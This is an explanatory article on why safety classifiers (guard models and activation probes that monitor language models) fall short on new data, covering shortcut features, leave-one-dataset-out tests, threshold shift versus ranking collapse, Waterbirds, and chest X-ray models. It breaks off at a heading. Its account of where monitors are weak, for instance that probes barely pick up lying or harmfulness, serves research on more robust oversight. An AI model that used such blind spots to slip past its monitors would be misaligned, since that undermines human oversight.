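# Why safety classifiers that pass their benchmarks fail on new data: shortcut features and cross-dataset tests

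## Safety classifiers and what a benchmark score measures

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. The text may be a prompt to a language model, the model's response, or a whole conversation. What counts as harmful varies by classifier. It may be a request for help with a weapon, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model past its own refusals), a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in an email or web page that the model processes on someone's behalf), or a deceptive answer. Companies that run language models use these classifiers to block messages or to pick out a few for a slower and more expensive check.

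Developers judge a safety classifier by its score on a benchmark, a collection of examples with known labels. Many classifiers score close to perfectly on examples from the collections that supplied their training data, but much worse on examples from other collections. A common explanation is that the classifier learned a feature that correlates with the label in the training collections but not elsewhere. Whether this explains a given drop depends on which score fell and on what kind of test.

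### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a safety classifier that reads text. It is usually a language model that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard. According to the safety benchmark *TRACE* (2026), a Llama Guard model compares a prompt or response with a list of risk categories and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Guard models are fairly large. The six that *GLiGuard* (2026) used for comparison had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and each has to process the whole text separately from the model it protects.

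An activation probe avoids that second reading. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a network, without changing the network, to measure how well a straight boundary could separate the classes there. Safety researchers later used probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this history.

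In its simplest form a probe computes

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector at one chosen layer and one chosen token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so w amounts to a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far the text lies along it. The probe flags the text if s exceeds a threshold. Training consists of finding the w and b that best separate labelled examples, typically by logistic regression, and the language model itself stays as it was.

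Results depend on which token's activation is used. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used the last token of the user's message, whose activation can carry information from everything before it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining tokens to spot conversations where a great deal is at stake. On that task, the last token alone was consistently poor, and averages over all the tokens did better.

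Probes are attractive mainly because they require almost no extra computation. They read activations that the model already computes in order to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, a negligible amount compared with running even a small separate classifier. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar quality. A probe on the final prompt token, such as those Sim and Park (2026) fitted in *Geometry-Lite*, also produces its score before the model begins its answer. However, probes require access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model do not have.

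### From a score to a decision

A probe outputs a score, and most guard models can also provide one, such as the probability they assign to the word "unsafe". The classifier flags an example when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

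Developers often choose the FPR first. For an FPR of 5%, they run the classifier on a set of harmless messages and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. That rate is high for a busy service, because with a million harmless messages a day, even a 1% FPR means ten thousand false alarms.

The third common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1, coin-flipping gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. AUROC summarises how well a classifier orders examples over the whole range of possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and so it can look healthy while the classifier does badly where it has to operate. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language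 models did, yet at an FPR of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. (The best language model they tried caught 55%.)

### Random splits and the rules they cannot tell apart

The standard way to get a benchmark score is a random train-test split. The developer shuffles the labelled examples, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this so that the result depends less on any one split. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats until every part has served as the test set. With either method, the test examples are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same sources as the training examples.

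A test of this kind is good at exposing a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, provided the split is clean. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a split that is not clean. The researchers studied probes for models that take a picture along with text, and one of their benchmarks pairs each picture with several requests. When they split it by request, 58.5% of its records shared a picture across the split, and a lookup table keyed to the image file's size in bytes recovered every held-out label. A probe's recall was 88.0% on that split, but 29.9% when all copies of a picture were kept on one side.

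Even a clean random split doesn't test whether a classifier will work on data that differ systematically from its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a classifier might learn by how far each one generalises. An *overfitted* rule gives the right answers on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A *shortcut* gives the right answers on both but fails on systematically different data. The *intended* rule works on all three.

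Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data perfectly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. A test set split off at random has the same three regularities, so a classifier using any of these rules gets a perfect score. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. Geirhos and colleagues stress that nothing in the training pictures indicated that people cared about shape. People decide which rule is the intended one, and that rule is harder to state precisely for "harmful" than for "star".

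Many safety datasets are *single-class*, meaning that all their examples carry the same label, and this creates particularly crude shortcuts. Suppose that a developer takes every malicious example from a collection of jailbreaks and every harmless one from an archive of office emails. A rule that labels text harmless if it has "From:" and "Subject:" lines, and malicious otherwise, would score 100% on the training data, on a random held-out portion, and in every fold of a cross-validation. But the rule is useless outside those two collections, where it flags a harmless question about hardwoods because it has no email header and passes a prompt injection that arrives inside an email. Collecting ten times as many jailbreaks and emails would not help, because the header rule would fit them just as well.

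Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark of malicious prompts, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, including the archive of emails from the energy company Enron. For examples from these 11 datasets, any feature that reveals which dataset an example came from also reveals its label.

Datasets with both labels are safer, but a classifier can still score well on them by using shortcuts. In MMSafeAware, one of the image-and-text benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues audited, a linear classifier on coarse colour statistics separated the two labels with an AUROC of 1.0. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on benchmarks for judging whether a described case breaks a written regulation. On one of them, which human experts labelled, a classifier that only counts words and never receives the regulation reached 0.957.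 High scores on such data show that a classifier can separate these particular labels, but not how it does so.

### Tests on other datasets

A test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule only if it includes data where the two give different answers. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier trained on and the data it later handles. The shift may be in format, topic, language, the people writing, or the share of harmful messages. Data from sources or conditions absent from training are called *out-of-distribution*. Researchers use three main test designs to measure the effect of distribution shift.

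The cross-dataset test that requires the least work is single-pair transfer, which means training on dataset A and testing on dataset B. A bad result proves that failure is possible, but it doesn't show whether the classifier learned something narrow from A or B is unusual. Reversing the datasets can also give a quite different result. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on VSCBench and applied it to MSSBench, where the false positive rate was between 1.7% and 13.6%, depending on the model and layer. When they set the threshold on MSSBench and applied it to VSCBench, the rate was between 55.0% and 79.5%.

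A transfer matrix has one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset, and its diagonal holds the ordinary in-distribution scores. If a row is weak everywhere off the diagonal, this suggests that the classifier learned something specific to its training set. A weak column suggests that the test set is hard or unusually labelled. Sadhu and colleagues built such a matrix for 20 areas of regulation and found an AUROC of at least 0.79 in all 380 off-diagonal cells. This is encouraging, but all 20 areas came from a single corpus with a single format. The matrix may also make classifiers look more brittle than they would be in practice, because each one is trained on just one dataset, while a developer with access to ten would use all ten. A dataset with only one class cannot supply a row, because a classifier cannot learn to distinguish classes from examples of just one.

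Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) comes closer to the developer's situation. With K datasets, the researcher trains K classifiers, each on all but one of the datasets, and tests each on the dataset left out. Fomin applied the method to malicious prompts, borrowing it from research on image recognition and other fields, where it is called leave-one-domain-out. One probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 under LODO.

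The result of a LODO test depends on which other datasets are included. If two datasets were built in the same way, holding out one leaves very similar examples in the training data, and the test will be too easy. For this reason, Fomin merged two datasets of password-extraction attempts that used identical instructions to the model. If none of the datasets resembles real traffic, the result can overestimate or underestimate how well the classifier would perform on that traffic. LODO also requires K rounds of training, which take minutes for a logistic regression but may be impractical for a guard model with billions of parameters. Finally, LODO measures a drop in performance without identifying its cause. A classifier that relied on email headers could show the same drop as one that had never seen a certain kind of attack.

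### A misplaced threshold and a broken ranking

A benchmark score can fall because of two different problems, which Zhang and colleagues call threshold shift and ranking collapse. For example, suppose a probe has its threshold at 0. On data like its training data, harmful examples score about +2 on average and harmless ones about −2, with individual scores within half a point of those averages. The table shows the same probe on three new datasets, each half harmful and half harmless.

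| Data | Harmful examples score about | Harmless examples score about | Recall | FPR | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | +2 | −2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| New, threshold shift | −1 | −6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| New, ranking lost | +1 | +1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| New, ranking reversed | −1 | +1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Under threshold shift, the probe misses every harmful example but still scores them all higher than the harmless ones, so moving the threshold to −3.5 restores a perfect result. If a new source adds the same vector d to every activation, for example through its formatting, then a linear probe's scores all change by w·d and their order stays the same. In the table, the two groups move by roughly the same amount, −3 and −4. Resetting the threshold requires only some harmless messages from the new source, and harmless messages are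 plentiful.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a lost ranking. If the ranking is reversed, flipping its sign would in principle work, but nobody can know that it needs flipping without labelled harmful and harmless examples from the new source, and anyone who has those can train a new probe. A threshold shift and a complete loss of ranking both appear as 50% in the accuracy column, so readers of a report that gives only accuracy cannot tell whether the probe has a fault that takes an afternoon to fix or needs replacing.

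Both faults occur in real classifiers. The probes of Sadhu and colleagues ranked examples almost as well in a new area of regulation as in their own, with an average AUROC of 0.943 against 0.952. Thresholds were less reliable. When set for an FPR of 5%, they gave a median FPR of 7% in other areas, and at least 26% to 31% in the worst twentieth of cases. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) also aimed for 5% when they set a linear probe's threshold on tidy, purpose-written instructions, but the probe flagged 19.8% of harmless messages from real chatbot users.

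Zhang and colleagues found a more serious failure. When they trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Even with a threshold chosen using the test labels, average recall at a 5% FPR stayed below 15%, while probes trained on the target benchmark reached 34% to 89%.

Single-class datasets also cause problems when used for testing. Accuracy equals recall if every example in the test set is malicious, and one minus the FPR if every example is harmless. Neither figure means much alone, because a classifier that flags everything gets 100% on the malicious set. A publicly available prompt-injection detector from the company Deepset came close to this in Fomin's tests, catching 99.8% of attacks but also flagging 82.4% of harmless prompts.

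AUROC is undefined on a single-class dataset because there are no pairs to compare. Researchers who run LODO on such datasets therefore pool the scores from all the held-out datasets and compute one AUROC. This pooled figure compares malicious prompts scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another. If the two classifiers' scores sit at different levels, the AUROC falls even if each classifier would rank its own examples well. A low pooled AUROC can therefore reflect poor ranking, mismatched score levels, or both, whereas the AUROC of a single classifier on one dataset measures only ranking.

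### Causes other than shortcuts

Taken literally, the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues classifies as a shortcut any rule that passes the in-distribution test and fails on other data. Saying that a classifier "learned a shortcut" then only restates that its score dropped on new data. The claim becomes informative when it specifies which feature the classifier relied on, and when the task is the same in both datasets. The tasks often differ slightly, and a drop may then have nothing to do with shortcuts.

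A classifier may score lower on new data simply because the examples are harder. Sim and Park judged three of their seven benchmarks in advance to be difficult, because they contain messages from real users and require finer judgements. AUROC on those three was about 0.07 lower for every method, although the probes had trained on examples from the same benchmarks, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the difference. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a larger drop. Five probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad contrast between harmful and harmless requests scored only 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched pairs. The cause could be a shortcut or the difficulty of the pairs, and Schwarz does not claim to know which. A partial check is to train a fresh classifier on the new dataset. If it does well on held-out examples, the examples are learnable and the old classifier failed to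 transfer, though the fresh classifier may have found a shortcut of its own. If it also does badly, the examples are hard for any classifier of that kind.

The label may also mean different things under different policies. A question about how to pick a lock can be harmful under one company's policy and acceptable under another's, so a classifier that applies the first policy faithfully will score lower on a benchmark built on the second. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes Alibaba's guard model, identifies this as a defect of plain safe/unsafe labels and adds a middle category, "controversial", for cases on which policies disagree.

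A classifier may also fail because the new dataset contains a kind of harm that its training data lacked. Sadhu and colleagues used a mixture of eleven datasets, some about regulations and some about general safety. When they held out one dataset at a time, the average AUROC on the missing dataset was 0.728. It fell to about chance when they held out all the regulation datasets (0.55) or all the safety datasets (0.48). The sensible remedy is to add examples of the missing kind of harm, but a classifier that relies on email headers may keep doing so no matter how many kinds of attack its training data include.

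All of these concern data that nobody designed to defeat the classifier. Robustness to people who rewrite a message until it passes is a separate question with its own tests.

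## Why training favours a shortcut: the bird-and-background experiments

Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, is a standard test case for shortcut learning. Its makers put a shortcut in deliberately, so they know what it is and how often it gives the right answer. Researchers rarely know this about a dataset of harmful prompts.

### Waterbirds

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

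The pictures fall into four groups by bird and background. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of these 4,795 pictures correctly.

The test set has 5,794 pictures, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). It splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so it contains enough of the unusual combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues report two figures. *Average accuracy* weights the four groups by their shares of the training data, so it estimates the ordinary in-distribution score. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. A ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on a large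 collection of everyday photographs, had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

Simpler classifiers show the same gap. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the features of a small pretrained image network, which is much like fitting an activation probe. The classifier correctly labelled 97.3% of the landbirds on land, but only 56.5% of the waterbirds on land.

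*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested more directly whether a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background. It blanked out the regions that the classifier had treated as foreground. The classifier still got more than 90% of the usual bird-and-background combinations right, and 30% to 35% of the unusual ones. If it had used only the background, it should have scored below 10% on the unusual ones, so some trace of the bird probably survived the masking.

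The association can also come from outside the Waterbirds training pictures. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, without training it on Waterbirds. The model's average accuracy was 75.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 47.2%. One plausible reason for the gap is that gulls on the web are usually photographed near the sea.

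### When the shortcut is the best available rule

A small example shows why even a perfectly trained classifier would use a shortcut. Suppose each example has two features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended feature x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean y and standard deviation 2, so it is informative but noisy. The shortcut a is also +1 or −1, and it equals y in 95% of the training examples. For a given label, x and a are independent.

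The best classifier adds up the evidence from the two features as log-odds, the logarithm of how much more likely an observation is under one label than under the other. They come to

from x: [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 × 2²) = 0.5x

from a: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 if a = +1, and −2.94 if a = −1

The classifier therefore computes s = 0.5x + 2.94a and predicts +1 if s is positive. No other rule has a higher expected accuracy on data like these.

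To outweigh a shortcut that points the wrong way, x must be more than 5.89 from zero on the correct side. If y is +1, x averages 1 and exceeds 5.89 in only 0.7% of cases. When the shortcut points the right way, noise in x overturns it in only 0.03% of cases. Accuracy on data like the training data is therefore 0.95 × 99.97% + 0.05 × 0.7%, or about 95%. The table compares this classifier with one that uses x alone when the shortcut changes.

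| Shortcut equals the label in | Both features: accuracy | Both features: AUROC | Intended feature only: accuracy | Intended feature only: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases, as in training | 95% | 0.97 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 50% of cases (uninformative) | 50% | 0.63 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 5% of cases (reversed) | 6% | 0.07 | 69% | 0.76 |

Using the shortcut is optimal for the training objective, because nothing in the objective or the training data indicates that the shortcut will stop working. This is not overfitting, since the classifier has memorised nothing and unlimited training data would lead to the same formula. A developer who compared the two classifiers on a random held-out portion of the data would choose the one with 95% over the one with 69%, and would be right to do so if future data resembled the training data. Moving the threshold afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because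 where the shortcut is uninformative, it adds noise to the ranking and lowers the AUROC below what x achieves alone.

### Simplicity bias

In the example, the shortcut supplies information that x lacks. That does not explain Waterbirds well, because the bird alone is nearly always enough to classify the picture. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on the same birds against plain grey and got a worst-group accuracy of 95.5% on grey-background test pictures. A network trained on the usual pictures could in principle ignore the background and do almost as well on every group.

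One reason training may favour a shortcut is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, it needs four.

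Shah and colleagues then built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. In one, every image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. To find out which half a trained network used, they swapped one half at random between test images. Swapping the vehicles made no difference to the predictions, whereas swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The vehicles were learnable too, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In another dataset, networks used one simple feature and ignored 249 more complex ones.

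Networks could rely on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complex, banded features that were right every time. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, although the same networks reached 100% once the simple feature was removed. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately perturbed examples, did not make them use the complex features.

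These are extreme constructions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks learned the other half of the image well when the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images instead of all of them. Even with a perfect shortcut, a new classifier trained on the network's internal activations could often recover the harder feature, though much less well for the vehicles than for simpler images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reported a way to make networks use the vehicle half.

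The training algorithm also matters, but which one works better can depend on how prominent the shortcut is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, with a newer one called Muon on digits that carried a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the more dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

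### Geometric and statistical skew

Simplicity bias cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also use shortcuts that are less reliable than the intended feature and no simpler. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies linear classifiers on tasks designed to be as easy as possible. A straight boundary on the intended feature separated the classes perfectly, while the shortcut took only two values and was sometimes wrong. The paper identifies two mechanisms that still lead the classifier to give weight to the shortcut.

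*Geometric skew* concerns the size of the weights. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side with a score of at least 1. Gradient descent moves towards this solution if it runs for long enough. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate real images grow with the number of images, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Classifying every image by the intended feature therefore takes large weights. Smaller weights are enough if the classifier uses the shortcut for the majority and the intended feature mainly to correct the few exceptions.

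Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. With the shortcut coded as +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

Reversing the shortcut lowers an example's score by 2w. An example with a score of 1 is then misclassified if w is above 0.5, which the lower bound guarantees when r is below 1/16. As the shortcut's correlation with the label weakens, exceptions become more common, r approaches 1, and the upper bound forces w towards zero.

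*Statistical skew* comes from how gradient descent proceeds. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first updates change each weight in proportion to the average of its feature multiplied by the label. If features take values of +1 and −1, that average is 1 for an intended feature that always matches the label and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for a shortcut that matches it 95% of the time, so the shortcut initially gains almost as much weight. Later updates reduce the shortcut's relative weight, but they are small because the losses have become small. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, even without geometric skew, the shortcut's share declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the share at step one thousand doesn't halve until step one million.

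To isolate this second mechanism in real networks, the researchers made a dataset with two versions of every image, one in which the shortcut indicated the correct label and one in which it indicated the wrong label. They then duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. The duplicates added no new points to separate, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut.

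*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition of the same form, in which the shortcut dominates when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Here β_s is the strength of the shortcut, α is the probability that it matches the label, and β_c is the strength of the intended feature. At a 95% match, a shortcut only needs to be about 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature to dominate. In simulations with a linear model, what the model learned about the exceptions, where the shortcut doesn't match the label, changed at the point the condition predicted.

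Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. Their theorems cover linear models on easy tasks, and they expect deep networks on real data to fail in further ways.

Whether more data helps depends on how often the shortcut fails in training. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which includes both the rule and the corrections for its errors. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only when it saves enough corrections. If a shortcut fails 5% of the time, a larger dataset contains more failures, and at some size the complex rule gives the shorter description. If the shortcut never fails in training, as with email headers in the first section's example,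 it needs no corrections however large the dataset is. Kasetty and colleagues also identify cases in which less data is safer because the unreliable feature is the complex one.

### Feature strength in text

In experiments from 2026, researchers tested which features language-model classifiers pick up when two features predict the label equally well. They chose 37 properties that a text can have or lack. Some were superficial, such as capital letters or language, and others were closer to what safety classifiers look for, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim).

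In a typical trial, one class consisted of code with Spanish text and the other of English prose. The researchers trained a classifier to separate them, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features indicate different classes. They repeated this for 663 pairs of features, with the correlation running each way. The main experiments compared full fine-tuning of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with linear probes on its activations. A language model wrote most of the passages, and both classes drew on the same list of topics so that the classifier could not use topic to predict the label.

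For each training method, the researchers could predict most outcomes from a single number per feature, which they call *feature strength*. As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the classifier will follow one feature over the other. Using strengths estimated from the other pairs, the researchers correctly predicted which feature a classifier would follow for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, 0 for o and so on) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest.

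A short calculation shows why a probe behaves this way. Suppose that, measured from the overall average, Spanish shifts a passage's activations by a vector u and English by −u, while code shifts them by v and prose by −v. The two training classes then have average activations u + v and −(u + v), and a simple probe's weights point along u + v. A passage of Spanish prose has activations around u − v, so its score is

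(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

Whenever language changes the activations more than code does, the score is positive and the probe puts the passage in the Spanish-code class. The probe classifies by whichever feature has the larger effect on the activations, even if the developer intended the other. Real activations fit this only approximately, but the measured size of each feature's effect was a good predictor of its strength for probes and a much worse one for fine-tuning.

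Fine-tuned classifiers were also easier to steer than probes. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made them rely on it more, but barely affected the probes. Making the weaker feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, had a moderate effect on fine-tuned classifiers and almost none on probes. On a 27-billion-parameter model, harmfulness became a considerably stronger feature for fine-tuned classifiers.

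The researchers also added counterexamples, which were passages from the missing combinations labelled according to the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training data, which fits the account of Kasetty and colleagues. Adding one of the two missing combinations in full corrected the classifier on the other in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

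These results deserve some caution because an AI system did most of the work under human direction and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote it up gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The trials also used perfectly correlated pairs and mostly synthetic text. Still, the low ranking of harmfulness and lying is a problem for anyone who collects harmful and harmless examples from sources that differ in style.

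### Repairs that use the groups

If the objective rewards the shortcut, one remedy is to change the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples, and in Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect that average. Sagawa and colleagues used *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of the worst group:

minimise over classifiers: the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

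In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each example's update by its group's weight. In the earlier worked example, with groups defined by label and shortcut, training with this objective would remove the shortcut and give 69% accuracy everywhere. That is a large drop in accuracy if the shortcut would have kept working. The drop is much smaller in Waterbirds because the bird is so informative.

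Group DRO was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training picture, including all 56 exceptions, and once every group's loss is close to zero, group DRO has little left to improve. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where hair colour correlates with gender, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every training example. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was then 84.6% with group DRO but only 21.3% with ordinary training, which kept average accuracy high at the expense of the exceptions. After further tuning, including an adjustment that put more emphasis on small groups, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, against 63.7% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 97.0%.

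Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so the developer must already know the shortcut and have marked it throughout the data. The labels can be somewhat inexact. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels in CelebA with labels for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

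Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a repair that takes less computation, *last-layer retraining*. They reasoned that a network that relies on the background might still have learned to recognise birds. They trained one without any of the unusual combinations, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% on pictures of the same birds against plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer, which turns features into a prediction, gave the background too much weight.

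The repair has two steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, on all the data.
2. Discard the final layer and fit a new one, by logistic regression, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The rest of the network stays as it was.

The second step amounts to training a linear probe on balanced data. The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds results, along with those of Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples a first network misclassifies. Ordinary training does better here than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the baseline.

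| Method | Group labels required | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Training set, and validation set for tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for tuning and for fitting the last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) present evidence that retraining the last layer helps mainly because the held-out data has better group balance. Researchers had previously noticed that it could help even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training set, which suggested that fresh data might be enough. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues also show that two newer methods implicitly balance the groups.

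Some methods try to discover the groups automatically. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) distinguishes methods that need no group labels from those that need them for training or validation. Even correct group labels may be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the existing methods it tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

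For safety classifiers, the first difficulty is often that one group has no examples. The first section's example of jailbreaks and office emails contains no malicious emails, so there are none for group DRO to weight more heavily or for a balanced retraining set to include. Someone has to find or write them, and must first notice that the email format is a shortcut. Attempts to repair probes for malicious prompts have also worked less well than the Waterbirds results would suggest, as the leave-one-dataset-out tests show.

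## Chest X-ray classifiers tested at other hospitals

The hospital where an X-ray was taken can become a shortcut without anyone planting it. If pneumonia is far more common among one hospital's patients than another's, and a network can tell the two hospitals' images apart, it can predict pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018).

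| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia | Patients' average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 47 |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 63 |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 50 |

Mount Sinai's rate is so high partly because most of its images are portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels, which come from radiologists' written reports, also differ. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted one as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

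The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each network on held-out images.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
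| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. At Indiana the differences were within the margin of error, which was wide because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

The network trained on data from both hospitals had the best in-distribution score, 0.931, and the largest drop, to 0.815 at Indiana. With a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test set and 77% at Indiana. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the increase.

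The 0.931 score on the combined images is suspicious because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. Combining the two sets can't have made the network better at reading lungs.

### How a hospital becomes a predictor of disease

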